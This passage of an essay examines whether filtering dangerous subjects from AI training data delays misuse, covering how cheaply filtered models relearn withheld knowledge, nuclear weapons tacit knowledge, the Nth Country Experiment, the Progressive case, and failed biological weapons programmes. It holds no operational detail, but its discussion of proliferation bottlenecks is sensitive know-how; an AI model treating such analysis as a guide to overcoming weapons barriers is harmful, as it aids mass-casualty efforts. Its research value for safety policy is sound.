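When the original training text grew ninefold, the amount of text needed to catch up after filtering alone hardly changed, so it fell about twelvefold as a share of the original. With suppression, the amount needed grew fivefold, but its share still fell. Whether catching up takes less text at larger scale depends on the method of removal and on whether the text is measured as an amount or as a share. All these amounts are small partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, which takes much less text than learning medicine.

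Maiwald and colleagues found a different pattern in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They withheld viral proteins from models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As in the medical experiments, larger models lost more from the filter. But larger models also needed more data to catch up, because their loss grew faster with size than their speed of learning did. Since every model had trained on the same amount of data, the larger models needed more as a share of their training data too. Even so, restoring the largest model's performance cost less than $80 in computing. These results support only the first half of premise 3.

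The protein models also did well on the withheld families only after training on data from them. Training on other viruses helped little, much as the chess model could not learn blocking from knight checks. Most of the evidence for easy recovery therefore involves further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

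Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no special knowledge and can arise from almost any part of it.

### From computation to years

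A slowdown in computation becomes a delay in years if one assumes how fast the computation used to train models grows. If it multiplies by g each year, then

years = log(slowdown) / log(g)

| Slowdown | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (document filtering) | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 7,000 (token filtering) | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |

With token filtering, a model needs over 200 times as much computation to reach the same capability as with document filtering. If the computation available for training grows tenfold a year, this adds only 2.3 years to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the computation needed.

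These numbers illustrate the scale of the effect but are not a forecast. Both growth rates are assumptions. Better training methods would raise the effective rate, while shortages of chips or power would lower it. The slowdowns come from models with at most 1.8 billion weights, trained without medical text and tested on predicting it. The slowdown could be quite different for a dangerous subject in a model hundreds of times larger.

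The table shows how long ago an unfiltered model would have been as good at medicine as today's filtered one. The wait until a filtered model catches up with today's unfiltered one would be longer if the slowdown keeps growing with scale. If the slowdown doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, and computation grows tenfold each year, the wait after token filtering would be 5.5 years instead of 3.8. The wait would be shorter if larger models instead begin to learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses, as Rathi and Radford think possible.

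The calculation applies to successive models, each trained on filtered data. A single model's weights don't improve with time, so a filtered model doesn't gain the missing knowledge without retraining. The delay ends early if another developer releases an equally capable model trained without the filter, or if someone retrains the filtered model on the missing subject.

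## Tacit knowledge and the claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

All the experiments so far measure what a model can state, predict or write. Premise 4 holds that this is enough for the harmful act, though somebody still has to carry it out. The history of nuclear weapons is relevant because several countries tried to build a bomb with another country's plans, and historians have described how those attempts went. Two sociologists who studied this history concluded that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons, because the practical skill needed to build them would die out if nobody used it.

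### What written instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summarizing it as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to do it. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He opposed plans for the state to direct research, and argued that only working scientists could manage science because so much of what they knew was personal. Historians and sociologists have since used the idea without necessarily sharing his politics.

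Collins (1974) argues in *The TEA Set* that even the purest knowledge depends partly on unstated rules. A pupil can learn to solve equations in a week, but only by relying on much that no teacher lists, such as that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink. To see how such knowledge spreads, Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built such a laser could make the simplest version in a few days. Success was easy to judge, because the laser either worked or it didn't.

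*Collins*, a web page on this research, quotes the 1985 book *Changing Order* as finding that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and contact with a go-between was not enough.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a result that was harder to reproduce. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that a sapphire crystal, once set vibrating, kept vibrating for far longer than anyone in the West could measure. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Moscow physicists then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow team still could not match the result. They succeeded in June 1999, when the same physicist came back. Soon afterwards, a member of the team repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

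Much of what the Glasgow team learned was quite simple. The visitor hung the crystal from a shorter thread, did most trial runs in a poorer vacuum to save time, and kept making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a disappointing reading. Someone could have put all of this in a paper, so Collins distinguishes several reasons why a reader may lack something an expert knows.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the reader lacks it | Can someone write it down? |
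|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the reader needs it, and the reader doesn't know to ask | Yes, once someone asks |
| Ostensive | Only pointing or showing conveys it | Not in words or pictures |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Yes, if someone finds out that it matters |
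| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their first language | Not at present, and perhaps never |

Collins found none of the last kind in the sapphire case, because both laboratories already shared the general language of science. The distinction matters for premise 4 because somebody may yet write down or work out knowledge that is missing from documents only because nobody recorded it, but knowledge that nobody can put into words will be missing from any text, however well a model rebuilds that text.

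What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to use it.

### The case for uninvention

Most experts on nuclear policy have regarded the invention of the bomb as permanent. One group of American scholars compared it to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprints a 1995 article written with Graham Spinardi that challenges this view. Their argument rests on four claims:

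- Explicit knowledge lasts. Short of a social catastrophe, nobody can lose information that many people have stored.
- Tacit knowledge can die out. Skills decay without practice, and they disappear if the people who have them train no successors.
- Designing and making nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
- Nobody can copy a lost skill from records. People have to create it again, and there is no reason in principle why that should be easier than it was the first time.

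It follows that if all work on the weapons stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, people could still build them but would have to reinvent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to stone toolmaking. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill, but they had to learn it by trial and error and cannot be sure that they work the stone as their ancestors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi take no position on whether such a break is likely or desirable.

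Hardly anyone would dispute the first two claims. The third needs evidence, and most of the article is about it.

### From physics to a working bomb

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, the physicist Robert Serber gave its first recruits five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. Many physicists thought the rest would be easy once enough nuclear material was available. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too simple. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

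Most of the additional work was engineering. The laboratory had to make parts to standards that no factory had needed to meet, and to invent ways to test whether they worked. In 1944 the staff discovered an unexpected property of reactor-made plutonium and had to abandon one of their planned designs, and Oppenheimer, the director, nearly resigned.

This history shows that the physics available in 1943 was not enough to build a bomb. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. The property of plutonium, for instance, was a fact that later programmes could read about. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the laboratory may mainly have needed explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They doubt it, but they call their conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not asked this question.

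### What the designers called judgement

By the late 1980s, American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics. If explicit knowledge could replace skill, it should have done so by then. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked nearly fifty current and former staff of the US weapons laboratories how they did their work, without asking about any particular weapon. The designers said that the programs left out important physics and that it took judgement to know which results to trust. Tests almost never gave exactly the predicted result, and designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive power was within 25% of it.

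One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. A newcomer with a suitable degree took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. By one estimate, the whole country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

The factories depended on judgement too. Written specifications were never exact enough to guarantee an identical product, so production staff learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, staff asked a designer to decide whether it mattered. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

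Designers held much of this judgement as a group. Senior designers reviewed junior designers' work, often harshly. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that rejection had left men in tears. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes a more general form of this idea, in which an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and individuals only draw on it. If weapons judgement is like this, a country could not preserve it just by keeping a few retired experts on call.

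The designers had reasons to stress how much their skill mattered. Some of their testimony came from a campaign against a nuclear test ban that threatened their work. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, grants that people's views on the content and importance of tacit knowledge tend to follow their social interests. But the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that the programs were enough.

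A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these designers had worked on advanced weapons with very small margins for error. Older, bulkier designs tolerate larger errors. The testimony is therefore much better evidence of what it takes to maintain a modern arsenal than of what a country would need to build a single crude bomb.

### Programmes that tried to copy

The spread of the bomb between countries is more direct evidence. If written plans were enough, a country with the plans and the necessary material should have found the rest straightforward.

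| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Personal contact with an earlier team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier team | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

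The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. The project eventually took many times that number. Khariton later said the team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and the finished bomb still differed from the original in small ways.

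Britain had a further advantage because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the laboratory's work. But they had not seen every part of the project, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it. The weapons work alone eventually employed more than a thousand people, not counting industrial workers. The team also changed the design, partly for safety, so even they did not produce an exact copy.

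Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still needed several years to make it work. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an American official who compared the design to a recipe, since having one doesn't guarantee that the first cake will turn out well. Dennis reaches the same conclusion about Pakistan and adds that China reportedly also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs.

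These cases are good evidence that plans alone did not make the task easy, but they don't show how much personal contact helps. Britain had such contact and took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which did not. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to Britain's smaller resources and to other government bodies that would not release skilled staff. In the laser study, by contrast, every laboratory attempted the same modest task, and the need for contact was much clearer.

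The number of years each country took to build an atomic bomb doesn't show how hard the bomb was to design. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually a far larger job than designing the weapon, and some were in more of a hurry than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design alone would take. They also found that tacit knowledge seems to matter less in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Of the four countries known to have made that move after the United States, three did it faster than the United States had.

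By 1995, when they wrote, the first test of every nuclear programme outside the United States seemed to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their view. If a great deal depended on skills that outsiders could not get, some of these tests should have failed. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell far short of its intended power, but it is an exception. Livermore is a weak counterexample, even though its first two tests failed when its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Dennis treats this as an excellent illustration of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, so its failures show little about whether a copy would have worked.

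Later programmes could buy equipment that earlier ones had to invent. Iraq had a large technical workforce, ample money and a thorough collection of published research, and it bought much of what it needed from Western companies. It began in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. Inspectors found at least five designs, which a leading American designer called "all primitive", though each was better than the last. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame a shortage of skilled people. Lack of skill was not the only obstacle, because an Israeli air raid had also put Iraq's reactor out of action in 1981.

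Libya went further and arranged to buy an entire production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Even with all the equipment, the country would have depended on its supplier for the skill.

### Why a second invention would be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to take their argument too far, the most important being that everyone now knows nuclear weapons are possible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify an effort on the American scale. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into a national priority almost at once. Britain's test later persuaded the French that a country without a superpower's resources could succeed, and China's test did the same for poorer countries.

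Collins found the same effect with another laser, the helium-neon type. Getting one started takes so much patience that a physicist said nobody would believe it could work without having been told, but "Once you know it will go you can do it." People who know that something is possible can treat a failure as a mistake to correct, whereas the first inventors had to wonder whether to give up. Such knowledge can also save work. The Soviet team knew which approaches had succeeded, so it didn't have to pursue as many at once as the Americans had.

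Forgetting practical skills would not remove this advantage. Only losing the historical record would, and the first of the four claims makes that very unlikely. The advantage weakens the last claim, that recovering a lost skill need not be easier than inventing it. Each skill may be just as hard to learn again, but the whole project would be easier to start, fund and plan.

People can also learn relevant skills outside weapons programs. Nuclear power stations train staff to work with nuclear materials, and several military and civilian industries teach other parts of the job. The first bomb makers also brought skills they had learned elsewhere. Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had taught themselves electronics through amateur radio. A country that gave up its weapons but kept its nuclear power stations would therefore still have some of the skills needed to rebuild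 them.

The remaining reason is that all the known programmes may have been more ambitious than necessary. The states running them wanted reliable arsenals, and nuclear material was so expensive that they did everything they could to avoid a failed test. Someone who obtained the material illegally and would accept an unreliable bomb might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a crude weapon would be fairly easy to make. He later co-authored a more cautious assessment that the work would need people with experience in several trades and that even they would run into serious problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi hope the later assessment is right but do not rule out the earlier one. The Nth Country Experiment, run by the American government in the 1960s, had examined the design part of the question.

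Because of these reservations, they argue that a lasting uninvention would require not only forgetting but also strict control of nuclear material and states that no longer want the weapons. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a rearming country and gives others more time to notice.

### Losing know-how without disarming

The same argument suggests that countries could lose important skills while keeping their weapons. There were some signs of this during an earlier pause in American testing, which began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Designers who remembered it told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people increasingly trusted the computer programs, especially as senior colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. In 1993, a year after the most recent American test, 22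 leading current and former members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One of them predicted that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

The best-known loss of weapons knowledge involves a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the United States needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, criticised the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for failing to manage the risk of having to make Fogbank again. According to the GAO, as quoted in Fox News's *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed*, the NNSA had barely documented how workers produced Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew the method had since retired or moved on. The refurbishment started more than a year late.

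The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which puts the extra cost at $69 million, disputes the usual lesson, arguing that the GAO found bad management rather than a shortage of expertise. The GAO did note that the National Nuclear Security Administration had a plan for avoiding delays with Fogbank, so better management might well have prevented some of the trouble. But both explanations can be true, since the agency had lost the knowledge and then dealt badly with the consequences.

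Fogbank shows that know-how can disappear in about twenty years, even in a country that still has the weapons, laboratories and money. It is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge in the strict sense. The stated cause was a lack of records, which suggests that staff could have written down at least some of what the agency lost. The delay was also much shorter than a full reinvention would take.

Nuclear testing is a better example, because the government deliberately tried to preserve the skill. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a 1993 presidential directive that required the United States to be able to carry out a test within two to three years. Staff held regular exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call on. Even so, the test teams broke up and most of the equipment fell into disuse. John Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, concluded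 that the testing process would "in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

Knowledge of the weapons themselves survived better. Ritchie draws on a study by Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, who describe the response to the end of testing as a kind of repair. The government paid for new experimental facilities and computer simulations, the laboratories reorganised around them, and officials adopted a new language of "stewardship". On this account, a community's knowledge lasts only while people keep maintaining and revising it together. That supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's belief that such knowledge is fragile. But the designers also replaced some of their old ways of knowing with new ones, which answers MacKenzie and Spinardi's worry about losing the knowledge by accident, at least for a government willing to spend enough.

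### Delay and determination

Ritchie extends the idea of uninvention from skills to everything that sustains an arsenal, including factories, organisations, budgets and the belief that the weapons are worth having. A country that stops producing weapons but keeps the rest in place can easily start again. Restarting becomes very hard once the workers have left, the plants have closed and the public has come to see the weapons as shameful. Loss of skill is only one part of this decline, and it speeds up as the other parts fail because people stop training for the work. Even then, Ritchie accepts that nothing can make disarmament permanent. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed.

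Dennis reaches a similar view from studying proliferation, and calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond. The delay is shorter if the programme can hire someone who already has the skill, as Iran reportedly did with a former Soviet weapons scientist.

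Premise 4, as stated, is therefore false for nuclear weapons. Even governments with good plans have found written knowledge insufficient, and also needed years of work by large staffs. A small group could not do that work, although it might settle for something much cruder.

Nuclear weapons are also an extreme case, because so much of the work of building them is industrial. A program that attacks a computer is text, so premise 4 is much more plausible for cyberattacks. Biological weapons fall in between, since they need less industry than a nuclear bomb but still depend on skilled laboratory work.

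## What it took to rebuild weapons knowledge from open sources

The Soviet Union and Pakistan both had another country's bomb design to work from. Other people have tried to work out how a weapon functions from public sources. Their position was much like that of a model that has lost a dangerous subject but kept the general science around it. Their successes are evidence for premise 2, and the work they left undone is evidence against premise 4.

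### The Nth Country Experiment

By the spring of 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts were discussing the "Nth country problem", where N stood for however many would follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore started a project to find out how hard it would be for newcomers to design a bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published the parts of the project's reports that the government has released.

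Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had new doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Under the ground rules described in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists had to produce a credible design for a weapon with enough explosive power to matter militarily, using only unclassified literature. None of them had designed weapons. They had written their theses on subjects such as liquid helium and radioactive decay, and had no training in several fields that bomb designers use.

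Livermore's staff ran calculations and experiments for them, using only published techniques, and never volunteered advice. James Frank, a weapons designer who helped run the project, said the staff would answer a question correctly without mentioning that the approach behind it was wrong. The two sides communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions.

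Dobson and Pipkorn worked on the problem half time and Selden full time. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The project took about three person-years, almost half of it spent writing reports. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of a hypothetical test of their design. Dobson later told journalists that Frank had said the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

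The physicists could have finished sooner if they had chosen the easier to design of the two kinds of bomb the United States used in 1945. They chose the harder one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, thought this was a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

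### What a design on paper leaves out

The experiment is good evidence that able people can rebuild the principles of a secret technology quickly. It is weaker evidence of how able they need to be. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because Livermore was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

Unlike the designers of the first bomb, they also knew that a bomb would work, and they could read twenty years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Much of that research had civilian uses, so the library held many of the supporting facts (see premise 1). The physicists still had to find the right questions, which they described as a major part of the problem.

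Outsiders cannot check how good the design was because the government deleted the main conclusions, most of the technical sections and the list of sources from the reports it released. The physicists had also noticed possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, so they may have had some help from information that should have been secret. The government deleted the details of those possible leaks too.

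Nobody built the bomb, and the experiment deliberately excluded engineering, manufacture and the production of nuclear material. An appendix estimated that facilities to produce the material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The physicists believed their design was credible without a test, but experts can be wrong about a design on paper. Dennis notes that Livermore's own first designs, which were novel, failed, and that one of the tests left the tower holding the device standing.

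Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the obstacle to a bomb was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how. The National Security Archive agrees that access to material is the most significant barrier. But the experiment can support the claim about know-how only for design, because it left out the engineering and so could not have shown whether a lack of engineering skill was an obstacle.

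### Public facts that become secret together

The physicists developed their design from open sources and their own reasoning, but it became an official secret as soon as they wrote it down. Under the Atomic Energy Act, most information about nuclear weapon design is secret no matter who produces it. Officials call such information "born classified". The laboratory could reveal that the experiment had succeeded using only unclassified sources, but almost every other detail was secret.

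The United States has a more general rule, called classification by compilation, for harmless items that become sensitive in combination. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals separately. For example, a delivery schedule, a list of suppliers and a staff directory might each be harmless, but together they could reveal the location of a secret project. The mosaic theory is the broader argument that an adversary can combine harmless pieces of information to learn something sensitive. Government lawyers use it to justify withholding documents that look harmless.

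A similar argument was central to a court case about the hydrogen bomb. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article about how the bomb works for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy to have its accuracy checked. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

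According to federal judge Robert Warren's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government claimed the right to censor even public-domain information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. The government also claimed that the core of the article had never appeared in print. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the first atomic bombs, supported this second claim in a sworn statement.

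The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. It also argued that the supposed harm was conjecture and could not justify stopping publication in peacetime. Its editor wanted to show the public that the country's security did not come from secrecy.

Warren sided with the government and temporarily banned publication of the disputed parts, although he knew of no earlier ban of this kind in American history. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble the public parts, since Morland had to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions or guess well. As an example, Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

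Warren worried that the article could spare a medium-sized country from trying approaches that wouldn't work, and so help it build its first hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb also required a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists and technicians. He also found that some of the article's concepts were new, so his ruling doesn't settle whether a court would ban an article made up entirely of public facts.

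The ban lasted about six months. According to the Free Speech Center, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper published a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also revealed the secret. The government then abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November.

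Warren's point about skill also applies to removing knowledge from a model. Withholding a finished article delays most readers considerably if only a few people can find and combine the pieces, but it achieves little if many can. The two letters suggest that Morland was not the only one who could. Similarly, removing a document that combines harmless facts helps a developer less as models get better at combining those facts themselves. Classification by compilation can restrict harmless facts because of what they reveal together, but a filter that judges training documents one at a time can't do this when the facts are spread across documents.

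### State biological weapons programmes

Morland and the Livermore physicists described a weapon but did not build one. The largest biological weapons programmes had plenty of knowledge and still struggled to turn it into weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that collecting information and expertise does not guarantee success. It also depends on how a programme organises its work, how well it is managed and whether its staff can share what they learn.

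Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same name draws on interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book's five cases: the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. After almost three decades, the American programme could research, produce and test biological agents but had no weapon that suited the armed forces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames divided management, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and a generally low priority.

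The Soviet programme had more money, people and facilities, but rigid central planning and secrecy led its staff to focus on following "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. It produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, yet by her account it never achieved what its leaders wanted. Both countries also had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, even though the documents were easy to move.

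The Iraqi and South African programmes were smaller and secret, and they achieved less. Their leaders chose staff for loyalty more than for skill, and fear influenced many of their decisions. Iraq started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists.

Part of the difficulty is that living organisms are less predictable than nuclear materials. They change over time and react to how people handle them, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Published papers leave out much of the experience that researchers use to deal with this. Philip Egert, one of the reviewers, mentions a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article.

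Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* gives a clearer example of how published instructions may not be enough to reproduce a result. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made a poliovirus from commercially available materials, and many people worried that anyone who read the article could do the same. Other scientists tried to repeat the work with the written instructions and free access to the materials, and failed. One preparation required judging when it was ready, a skill that the original team had acquired through practice and that even specialists in this virus found hard to learn.

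In a second example, from 2008, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute constructed the complete set of genes of a small bacterium. The work took ten researchers several years, with help from three specialist companies. Vogel uses both cases to argue against what she calls the "biotech revolution" model, which predicts that biological skills will become easier to acquire as materials, equipment and information spread. She prefers a model of slow evolution, based partly on case studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful.

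Her article dates from 2013, and slow change in the past does not guarantee slow change in the future. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims will still hold for newer gene-editing tools, which are far easier to use than earlier methods. The answer will probably differ between tasks, since a tool can simplify one step and leave the others just as hard.

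### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo made the best-documented attempt by a group without state backing to develop chemical and biological weapons. The cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had tried biological weapons first. Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical attacks because those had caused casualties, so little was known about the biological work until *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reported on interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

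Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices abroad. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out its crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

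The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work on viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria, with which he had no practical experience. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult's money and its members' scientific training did not make up for the missing experience.

The work began in 1990, after the cult did very badly in a parliamentary election. Members made large quantities of material and released it at several sites around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its facilities. It resumed the work in 1992, apparently on a whim of its leader, Shoko Asahara, and carried out more attacks in 1993, which also failed.

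Bleek thinks the attacks most likely failed because the cult never had organisms capable of causing the intended harm. Its members had avoided ordinary suppliers for fear that the police could trace a purchase. They then moved to large-scale production without confirming that what they had was dangerous. The attacks would probably have failed anyway because of several other shortcomings, so knowing how to correct one might not have been enough. Egert adds that the cult lost practical knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

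Aum did kill people with sarin, which suggests that its biological failures were not due to incompetence alone. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that biological work needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a suitably trained person can follow a chemical recipe. If he is right, premise 4 may hold for some chemical weapons even though it fails for many biological ones. The comparison is imperfect because Aum turned to chemical weapons partly because its biological weapons had failed, and its members differed in their training.

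### How far each attempt got

| Attempt | People | What they lacked | Time | What they achieved | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Three physicists with new doctorates | Classified information and weapons experience | Under three years, partly part-time | A bomb design that Livermore judged would work | Nuclear material, engineering, manufacture and testing |
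| *The Progressive* | One freelance writer | Official access to classified information | Not stated in the ruling | An article that a judge considered useful to a medium-sized country | Everything beyond a description |
| American biological programme | A large state organisation | Unified management and consistent priority | Almost three decades | Research, production and testing | A weapon that suited the armed forces |
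| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme | A small group within a rich cult | Practical experience with bacteria and, probably, a dangerous organism | About three years, with a break | Releases that apparently harmed nobody | Every essential stage |

Able people rebuilt explicit principles quickly when they had plenty of relevant literature and someone competent to check their reasoning. Producing something that worked took practice, materials and organisation, and often years of trial and error. But the table compares principles from nuclear physics with practical work in biology, so some of the contrast may come from the difference between the fields. A better test would give the same people a design task and a construction task in one field, but nobody has published such a test for weapons.

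### Whether the failures were accidents of management

If the biological programmes failed mainly because of bad management, a better-run group with the same knowledge might succeed. Bleek attributes Aum's failures as much to its "often bungling approach" as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying after each failure, and a more patient group might have learned more from its mistakes.

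Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that much of the bad management came from the nature of the work. A secret programme cannot recruit openly, seek advice freely or let its teams compare results, and leaders who fear betrayal prefer loyal staff to skilled ones. This argument is persuasive for secret programmes but explains the American failure less well, because the United States had a large scientific community and could have given its programme better management and a higher priority.

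Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, broadly accepts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that these weapons are hard to make but thinks she never defines success. The American and Soviet armed forces wanted weapons with predictable effects that would not endanger their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people does not need that precision. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Hymans points out that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the Soviet Union was then still years from large-scale tests of an anthrax weapon.

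He also questions her explanation of the differences between programmes. If the Soviet system was as bad for science as she says, it is unclear how it achieved anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from interference, whereas Iraqi scientists could not avoid interference from Saddam Hussein. South Africa's programme failed only by the standard of mass-casualty weapons, since it did supply means of assassination, which was its main task.

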